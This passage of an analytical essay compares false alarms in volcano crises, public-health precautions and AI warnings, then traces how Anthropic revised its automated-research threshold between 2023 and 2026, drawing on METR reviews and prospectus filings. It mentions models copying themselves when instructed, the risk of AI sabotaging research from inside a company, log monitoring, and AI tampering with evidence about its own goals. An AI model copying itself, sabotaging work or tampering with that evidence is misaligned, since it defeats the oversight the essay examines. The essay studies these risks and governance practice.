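Stating the probability helped more. Participants who saw only the advice made choices with an expected cost of $1,052 a night, compared with $1,002 for those who also saw the probability. The best possible choices would have cost $920, so stating the probability eliminated more than a third of the avoidable loss. It also increased trust and made people more likely to follow the advice.

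The experiment compared only groups that had many false alarms, so it does not show what would happen if false alarms were rare. Participants also got 60 quick results, while an AI developer might issue one public alarm a year and never learn whether it was right. Unlike the participants, the people who respond to AI alarms are mostly executives, officials and technical staff, who can read the evidence behind an alarm but may have strong reasons to dismiss it.

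### Guadeloupe and Nevado del Ruiz

Two volcanic crises show the harm each kind of mistake can do. On July 8, 1976, La Soufrière, a volcano on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, exploded after a year of increasing earthquakes. About 25,000 people left voluntarily within days (Beauducel, 2008). The volcanologist Haroun Tazieff then announced that there was no risk. Other scientists thought a devastating eruption was possible, partly because of a report that the ash contained fresh volcanic glass, a sign that new magma was near the surface. That report turned out to be wrong.

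In mid-August 1976, the authorities ordered about 70,000 people living near a volcano in Guadeloupe to leave, and they stayed away for four to six months. The volcano threw out old rock and ash in 26 explosions, but there was no major eruption and nobody died. *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)* (Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues, 2015) cites an estimate that the evacuation cost 60% of Guadeloupe's annual GDP per head. Some people still consider the evacuation unnecessary, and the crisis left a lasting distrust of science.

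Komorowski and colleagues think the evacuation was reasonable. A later analysis of the evidence available on August 31, 1976, put the chance of a magmatic eruption, perhaps with a devastating blast, at about 40% and the chance of no eruption at about 50%. A government that evacuates whenever the risk is 40% is right to do so, even though most of its evacuations will turn out to be unnecessary.

The distrust probably had other causes besides the false alarm. Scientists had contradicted one another in public, and the island had no accepted emergency plan. The evacuation also reinforced an existing policy of moving banana exports away from the town of Basse-Terre, which helped ruin the town's economy.

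At Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, the mistake was waiting too long to act. National Research Council's *The Eruption of Nevado Del Ruiz Volcano Colombia, South America* (1991) reports that experts recognized the risk well before the eruption of November 13, 1985, and that many people worked on emergency plans. But local officials in the town of Armero never recognized the danger. According to reports collected by the council, radio announcements and a priest urged people to stay calm that evening. At about 7 p.m., members of an emergency committee asked the Red Cross to prepare to evacuate Armero and two other towns. Mudflows buried Armero later that night, and about 23,000 people died in the disaster.

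Voight (1990), in *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe*, concludes that the authorities were unwilling to bear the economic or political costs of an early evacuation or a false alarm. Those costs could have been large if people had left weeks before the eruption. But by the evening of the eruption, Armero's residents needed to spend only one night on higher ground, and the costs of a false alarm would have been small.

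These two volcano cases show that a false alarm and a missed warning can do unequal amounts of harm, and that fear of a false alarm can do harm even when no earlier false alarm has damaged trust. They cannot show how often volcano warnings are correct, because they were chosen for their outcomes.

### The review of 88 alleged false alarms

Critics of precautionary rules often say that regulators act on imaginary dangers. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and judged that only four of them were.

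| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Evidence still inconclusive | 32 |
| Real risk | 28 |
| Regulators never acted | 11 |
| Critics had looked at only one of the risks | 7 |
| Precaution could create another risk | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms should not prevent warranted precautions. Of the 88 cases that critics had cited as false alarms, they found that four (4.5%) were. That is surprisingly few, since the critics had presumably chosen their best examples, but the number depends heavily on the criteria. A case counted as a false alarm only if the government had regulated the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk was absent. If only the cases judged real or false count, the share is four of 32, or 12.5%. Adding the 32 inconclusive cases puts the share anywhere from 6% to 56%, depending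 on how those cases turn out.

The requirement for regulation also excludes some damaging scares. Fear that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine caused autism lowered vaccination rates in Britain, but the case does not count because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. A company's voluntary decision to withhold an AI model would not count either.

A risk classed as "real" did not necessarily justify the response to it. Acid rain is classed as real because it damaged certain sensitive forests, although most forest ecosystems were not known to be affected. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the method uses "questionable criteria to label many highly uncertain risks as 'real'". Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify the cases differently. The review shows that many alleged false alarms were not false, but it cannot establish what share of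 all precautions are needless.

The 1976 US swine flu vaccination program, one of the four genuine cases, shows the direct costs of a false alarm. After a new strain infected soldiers at a base in New Jersey, the government set out to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people got the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December, officials had received reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and the disease was more common among vaccinated people. The program and the lawsuits that followed cost roughly $225 million.

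The decision still looks defensible on the information available at the time. The 1957 flu pandemic had killed about 70,000 Americans and cost the country about $7 billion. If vaccination could have prevented all the economic losses of a similar pandemic, spending $225 million on it would have been worthwhile even with only about a 3% chance of a pandemic, without counting the lives saved. But one adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. Officials rejected this because distributing the vaccine would have taken too long. Faster distribution might have let them wait, and a false alarm would then have cost much less.

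### Three AI warnings

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text, and withheld the full version because people might use it for disinformation or spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two outside researchers had already built and published a similar model in August.

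OpenAI's warning was a false alarm about GPT-2 itself. This is unusually easy to judge because OpenAI later made the full model freely available, and it caused no serious harm. Minor misuse may have gone unnoticed, and the delay gave people some time to prepare. The delay also did little direct harm, mainly keeping most researchers from studying the full model for nine months. Any indirect harm is harder to assess. Sceptics have often cited GPT-2 as an example of hype, but nobody has shown that it made anyone ignore a later warning.

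In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that two freely available AI models had crossed a "red line" by copying themselves. The researchers gave each model software tools and told it to make a working copy of itself. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in half of the trials, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B succeeded in 90%.

The line is not defined exactly enough to tell whether the models crossed it. Earlier that year, an international group of scientists had proposed that no AI should be able to copy itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The models did the copying themselves, but people had told them to and had supplied the computer. The experiment did not test whether the models could obtain servers elsewhere or keep running while someone tried to remove them. If the announcement meant that these models could escape human control, it was almost certainly a false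 alarm, because the *International AI Safety Report* judged more than a year later that AI systems still lacked the necessary capabilities.

The third warning is OpenAI's announcement in August 2026 that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI confirmed the rating less than a month later, so the warning about capability was correct, at least on the company's reading of its own threshold. The main doubt is that the same company issued and confirmed the warning. No catastrophe followed, but OpenAI had added safeguards, so the lack of one does not make the warning a false alarm.

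OpenAI's warning was easier to check than the Fudan announcement because it concerned an ability that further tests could measure. If those tests had shown that the model lacked the ability, the pauses in training would have been a direct loss from the false alarm, and the company could have explained why the first results were misleading.

### When nothing follows an alarm

A developer can also lose trust by ignoring its own threshold. If a model passes the threshold and the developer does nothing, or moves the threshold, outsiders may conclude that the promise to act was never serious. The developer avoids the immediate burden of a precaution but makes its next promise less believable.

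Concern about this has led to a proposal for "retroactive if-then commitments", under which developers would act as though they had made strict promises several years ago. In 2020, for example, a cautious person might have wanted a pause if an AI seemed to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things, or come close. Supporters of the proposal therefore think developers should pause now, at least until safety researchers have agreed on the necessary safeguards and developers have fully put them in place. They consider a near miss enough because they want developers to stop when a system looks potentially dangerous, without waiting for certainty.

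The proposal addresses a real problem. Each new model usually goes only a little beyond the last, so people get used to behavior that would once have alarmed them. A threshold that seemed sensible in advance can look naive by the time a model reaches it, even if nobody has learned anything reassuring.

But nobody made these promises, and people can imagine ones that suit their present views. Researchers have also learned more since 2020. They may have expected a particular warning sign to come with other dangerous abilities that the models turned out not to have, and keeping the old threshold would then mean acting on a known mistake. The proposal works better as a check on a developer that wants to relax a threshold. The developer could publish what it would have said about the same test result three years earlier and explain what has changed since.

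Outsiders still have to judge whether a developer that relaxes a threshold has learned something or is avoiding its obligations. Suppose an honest developer would find good reason to relax a threshold 30% of the times that a model reached it, while a dishonest one would relax it every time. One such change multiplies the odds that the developer is dishonest by about 3.3, and three in a row multiply them by 37 if the honest developer's reasons are independent each time. A developer like Anthropic, which has revised its thresholds more than once, therefore needs to give better evidence with each change.

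Thresholds set deliberately low will sometimes need to rise. A change is more credible if it is made before anyone knows the test result, or if an outside body has approved it. If the first response to crossing a threshold is only more testing, the developer can do it every time and has less reason to raise the threshold.

### Limiting the damage

When a developer states the probability of danger, a false alarm is harder to mistake for a failed prediction. A developer that gives a model a 2% chance of being dangerous is also saying that the model is probably safe. Even after 50 independent alarms at 2%, there would be a 36% chance that none had been correct. If a developer says only that its model "may be dangerous", outsiders can't tell whether a series of false alarms is surprising.

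Numbers have also helped people in experiments other than the road-salting task. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* reports two experiments in which people understood tornado warnings better when the warnings included probabilities.

However, small probabilities can lead people to do too little. In another of LeClerc's experiments, salting was worthwhile from about a 17% chance of freezing. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, participants who saw the probability salted less often than those who saw only a temperature forecast. An AI alarm may be worth acting on at 2%, and people could be even more tempted to do nothing at that level. The developer should therefore state the recommended response and the reason for it along with the probability.

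A comparison with the usual risk may also help. LeClerc cites an estimate that 1.25% of smokers get lung cancer, which sounds low until it is compared with 0.22% of non-smokers. In the worked example, the developer could say that the chance of danger is 2% after the alarm, up from the usual 0.5%. LeClerc warns that such comparisons can also make people too cautious, so the developer should give both numbers rather than just say that the risk has quadrupled.

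Experts should disclose their disagreements when they issue the alarm. Hansen and Tickner draw this lesson from the swine flu case, in which some of the scientists President Ford consulted felt the decision had already been made. In Guadeloupe, experts disagreed in public, but as rivals who each claimed to know the truth. An AI developer could instead publish the range of estimates from its staff and outside reviewers and say which test results would change their minds.

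The evidence for explaining alarms afterward comes from cases like these, not from experiments. A developer could promise to report by a fixed date the results of follow-up tests, what losses the precaution caused and whether the threshold will change. If the tests cannot settle whether the danger was real, the developer should say so, because calling the case a false alarm would give people an unsupported reason to ignore the next alarm.

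## Anthropic's automated-research threshold, 2023 to 2026

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold for automated AI research in its safety policy. It relied on a forecast, since it did not think its newest released model had reached the threshold. Over the previous three years, Anthropic had changed what the threshold measured, how it was defined, and what the company would do once it was met.

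### From self-replication to research

In 2023, the first version of the policy set a threshold for "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly a model's ability to keep itself running and spread without human help. A model that reached the threshold needed the company's next level of safeguards, ASL-3.

In October 2024, Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint. A model that reached it would get more testing, and the company would prepare stronger safeguards faster but would not have to apply them. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic explains that it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and had since concluded that abilities at that level did not call for ASL-3.

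Anthropic also reviewed its compliance with the first policy and lists several lapses in its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). The tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer that the policy called for. Some tests omitted basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the lapses posed minimal risk, though skipping these techniques widens the elicitation gap.

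The 2024 revision added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. Anthropic was concerned that such models might cause rapid, unpredictable progress that outpaced its ability to evaluate the risks. Anthropic also stopped specifying the tests in advance and instead had to make a positive case that each model was far enough from the threshold. This follows the "not ruled out" rule, but it is no longer strictly a tripwire, because no predefined result triggers the response.

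In March 2025, Anthropic split the research threshold into two levels. The lower was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher was a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. At the lower level, the company worried more about AI systems sabotaging its work from the inside than about theft, so it required a written case for any model that crossed that level. The case had to identify the main risks from misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them.

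In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level of the threshold, but wrote that ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. As with the safeguards for Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic acted without settling the question, and its response let it keep selling the model.

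### Three definitions in 2026

Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Version 3.0 described dramatic acceleration as compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) clarified that it meant the pace of progress, compared with what the company would expect if AI contributed little to the research.

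Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, can be met in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is dramatic acceleration, which has three parts:

1. Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
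2. Automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
3. If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate even more.

The July version added the comparison with the fastest past rate and changed "could" in the third part to "seems likely". Both changes made the threshold harder to meet. Suppose progress without AI would slow to half its historical rate because ideas were getting harder to find, and AI made up the difference. Progress would be twice as fast as without AI, which would satisfy the April comparison, but no faster than before, which would fail the July one. Anthropic explained that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic "recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up the building of better AI, and that a steady pace gives little reason to expect this. It admitted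 that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

### What a doubling means

The policy gives an example of doubled progress. Suppose that in a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and their algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these have the same effect as 3 × 3 = 9 times as much computing power. Two normal years bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times, so progress has doubled when that gain comes in one year.

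Doubling researchers' productivity achieves far less. In Cotra's simple model of research speed-ups, the pace of algorithmic improvement rises only with the square root of labour. The table applies that model to Anthropic's example, assuming that computing power keeps tripling every year.

| What doubles | Gain from algorithms | Total gain in a year | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3× | 9× | 1 |
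| Researchers' productivity | 4.7× | 14× | 1.2 |
| Pace of algorithmic improvement | 9× | 27× | 1.5 |
| Pace of overall progress | 27× | 81× | 2 |

Doubling the overall rate of progress requires algorithms to improve three times as fast, which in this model takes a ninefold increase in researcher productivity. A company whose researchers had truly become twice as productive would therefore still be far below the threshold.

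### The evidence up to August

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk that Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined this argument in May.

METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. METR recommended that Anthropic look for leading indicators.

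METR accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's report because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a major field of research. Anthropic was probably right about the risk, but its report did not show this, and METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone.

Other productivity claims were also hard to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what Anthropic meant by a fourfold gain from its Mythos model. On one reading, AI was as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The post calls a gain that large very unlikely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this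 almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude was now writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products and systems, and AI was making research significantly faster. The report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2" (quoted in Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). Anthropic was fairly confident that other causes had produced the speed-up in 2025, but thought AI had been a key factor in sustaining it.

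According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence than before. Its best task-based tests had saturated, so the judgment now depended much more on estimates of the company's overall pace.

### METR's reviews in November

METR published two further documents on November 5, a review of the August report's section on automated research and an assessment of how much Anthropic had sped up by October. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic had invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

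The private version of the August report was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

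In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean a 76-fold gain in a year instead of an 81-fold one, a difference too small for any available measurement to detect. The public statement was literally true, but it implied a margin that did not exist.

METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models as of July 15 had already crossed the threshold. But Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned toward thinking the models had not.

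The assessment for October had more data, including scores for models that Anthropic had not released. METR's main analysis used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Brinsa reports that scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Progress had also been fairly slow before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was.

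Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic estimated the acceleration at about 1.7 in its documentation for an earlier Haiku model, and that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate to about 1.9. Outsiders who see only released models would therefore have detected less of the change.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase in pace by October, which complicates the comparison with the threshold. If the pace doubled and other factors caused a fifth of the increase, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times as fast as before. The actual pace would then be only about 1.7 times the pace without AI (2/1.2). For that ratio to reach 2, the overall pace would have to be about 2.7 times the old one, which is within the range METR considered possible but well above its best guess.

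On this strict reading, Anthropic had probably not met the threshold by October. But the second part of the definition requires only that automation plausibly account for a "substantial" share of the doubling, which would be an odd condition if the doubling already excluded all other causes. On a looser reading, a doubling of the historical pace that is mostly due to AI is enough. The same data can therefore meet the threshold on one reading and not on the other.

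Cotra took something close to the looser reading, writing on November 6 that, based on METR's assessment and the policy's wording, Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Cotra also called the assessment the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. The third part of the definition, that the trend seems likely to bring even more acceleration, is harder for outsiders to judge. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

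Anthropic also redacted most of the other evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Speeding up other laboratories is a safety concern as well as a commercial one, but the redactions left readers relying on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words.

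### Google DeepMind's steadier pace

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

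AI was writing most of the code at both companies, but only Anthropic's progress seemed to have doubled. The share of code written by AI is therefore a poor measure of acceleration. The difference may be real, since Anthropic might have used AI more effectively or had more room to improve after its slow period. But the companies also used different indexes and baselines, and METR's alternative estimates for Anthropic went as low as 1.1, which would be hard to distinguish from a steady pace.

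Google DeepMind's account also changed within weeks. In an interview that The News International reported in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The two statements give very different impressions, though both could be true if AI contributed to those gains without raising the overall rate. No outside evaluator has published an assessment of Google DeepMind comparable to METR's work at Anthropic.

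### Three versions of the prospectus

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR finished its work. Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26 and amended it twice in the next 15 days. Zinner compared the passages on acceleration.

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| October 26 | It "may not identify a significant acceleration" until afterward |
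| November 2 | It had failed to identify one in time in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 10 | It had determined that it had met the threshold |

In the last version, Anthropic wrote that its determination was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It did not rely on observations of its current models. It removed an earlier statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, and added that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications".

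The day before, Anthropic had published the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. The company did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain, and it thought the model was not close to replacing its research staff. The two documents are consistent because the policy lets Anthropic act on progress it expects as well as progress it has observed.

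This feature of the policy is sensible because a benchmark trend lags behind research speed. The research behind a model happens well before anyone can test the model. Anthropic had just admitted that it noticed an earlier acceleration only after it happened. If it had waited for released models to confirm the doubling, it would have applied the safeguards after the research process had already changed.

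But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement. The prospectus does not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Zinner points out that the company's redactions kept METR from sharing forecasts for future models, among other material. METR could at least examine the data behind the 1.97 figure and explain why it disagreed with the public wording. The public has no comparable way to examine the November 10 determination.

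The setting also gave the company conflicting incentives. Investors can sue over risks that a prospectus leaves out, which is a reason to disclose early, but the news might also please them. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the October version, describes the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. The November 2 amendment listed $895.4 billion in commitments to buy computing power, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). A company with such commitments has strong reasons to avoid a long halt but little reason to hide that its research is speeding up.

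### What happens after the threshold

Anthropic divides its response into plans it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do and recommendations for the whole industry.

| Subject | Anthropic's own plans | Recommendations for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Theft and misuse | Ambitious research projects on security; internal testers who find more ways around safeguards than outside participants do | A strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not use or steal a model to cause catastrophe |
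| People inside the company | Logs of all critical AI development, which AI searches for suspicious behaviour | Controls that would stop even the chief executive from misusing the models |
| The models' own behaviour | Systematic tests of the models' tendencies, including study of their internal workings | A strong argument that the models lack dangerous goals, allowing for the possibility that AI has tampered with the evidence |

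Anthropic can carry out its plans by doing the work they describe, even if that work doesn't make its models safe. The recommendations require a developer to show that its models are safe. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following the recommendations on its own, for the competitive reasons it gave in February. None of its own plans for this threshold is a pause in training or release.

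Anthropic had already finished some of the work. It launched the security projects by April. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met its goal for internal testing on October 6, almost three months early, with an automated system that it compared with the outside testers of its safeguards against biological weapons. One advantage of stating the response in advance is that the company could begin before it reached the threshold.

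The policy also requires an outside review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the research threshold. The November determination did not identify such a model, so the company could argue that this requirement does not yet apply. But its plans for the threshold include a risk report with outside review, and the trust that elects most of its board can demand one. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, so the next is due by mid-February 2027.

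Anthropic went beyond these plans on November 30, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In September, Amodei had called on the whole industry to slow down. Since April, the policy had stated explicitly that Anthropic could pause even when the policy's rules did not require a pause.

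The pause is more burdensome than anything in Anthropic's list of plans, and is some evidence that the company takes the danger seriously. But pausing releases does not by itself slow automated research, because the models speed up that research inside the company. The pause mainly protects against misuse by customers and failures in the outside world. To limit the feedback from one generation of models to the next, Anthropic would have to restrict its own use of its models.

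### Learning or moving the line

There are good reasons to see the revisions as learning. Anthropic described its 2023 threshold as a provisional guess, and the guess was probably too low. Two months after the company replaced it, the Fudan researchers reported that freely available models could copy themselves when told to, and no disaster followed. In April 2026, Anthropic removed an ambiguity that could have greatly changed the result. The July comparison with the fastest past rate also fixed a problem, since a company emerging from a slow period could otherwise mistake a recovery for an acceleration. METR raised much the same concern about Anthropic's data.

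The July revision is also the best evidence for the less charitable reading. Anthropic made the threshold harder to meet on July 8, and METR considers it plausible that the company had crossed even the harder version by July 15. By August, Anthropic's private estimate was just below two. Nobody has shown that the company revised the definition to avoid crossing the threshold, and its published reasons are good. But a change deserves the least trust when a company makes it close to the threshold and without an outside body's approval, as Anthropic did.

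In November, Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of its expectations, though it could have cited the Mythos 5.2 assessment, the wide range of estimates or the researchers who in July had leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed as reasons not to. This is evidence against the suspicion that it was trying to avoid the threshold.

However, Anthropic had greatly reduced what this declaration would require. The 2024 policy retained a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The February 2026 rewrite replaced that commitment with plans, recommendations and promises that depend on competitors. Williams and Freund had suggested that a milder response would make the company more willing to admit it had reached a threshold, and the November declaration fits that prediction. The revisions to the definition seem mostly to reflect learning, but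 the change in the required response changed the policy much more than any of them did. Anthropic justified that change by citing its competitors' behaviour, not new evidence that automated research was less dangerous.

Anthropic's reliance on a single threshold was part of the difficulty, because it needed at least two. METR calls this an early-warning threshold, but by the time progress has doubled, researchers may already be several times as productive and have little time left to prepare. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding responses might be sensible. With a threshold at, say, 1.5 times the normal pace, the August figures would clearly have triggered it, and the dispute over whether 1.97 was below two would have mattered much less.

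Anthropic can still make the forecast behind the November determination checkable by giving it to an outside evaluator now and publishing it once the details are too old to help competitors. Outsiders could then compare the acceleration Anthropic expected with what happened, and judge whether its expectations are a reliable basis for the next threshold.
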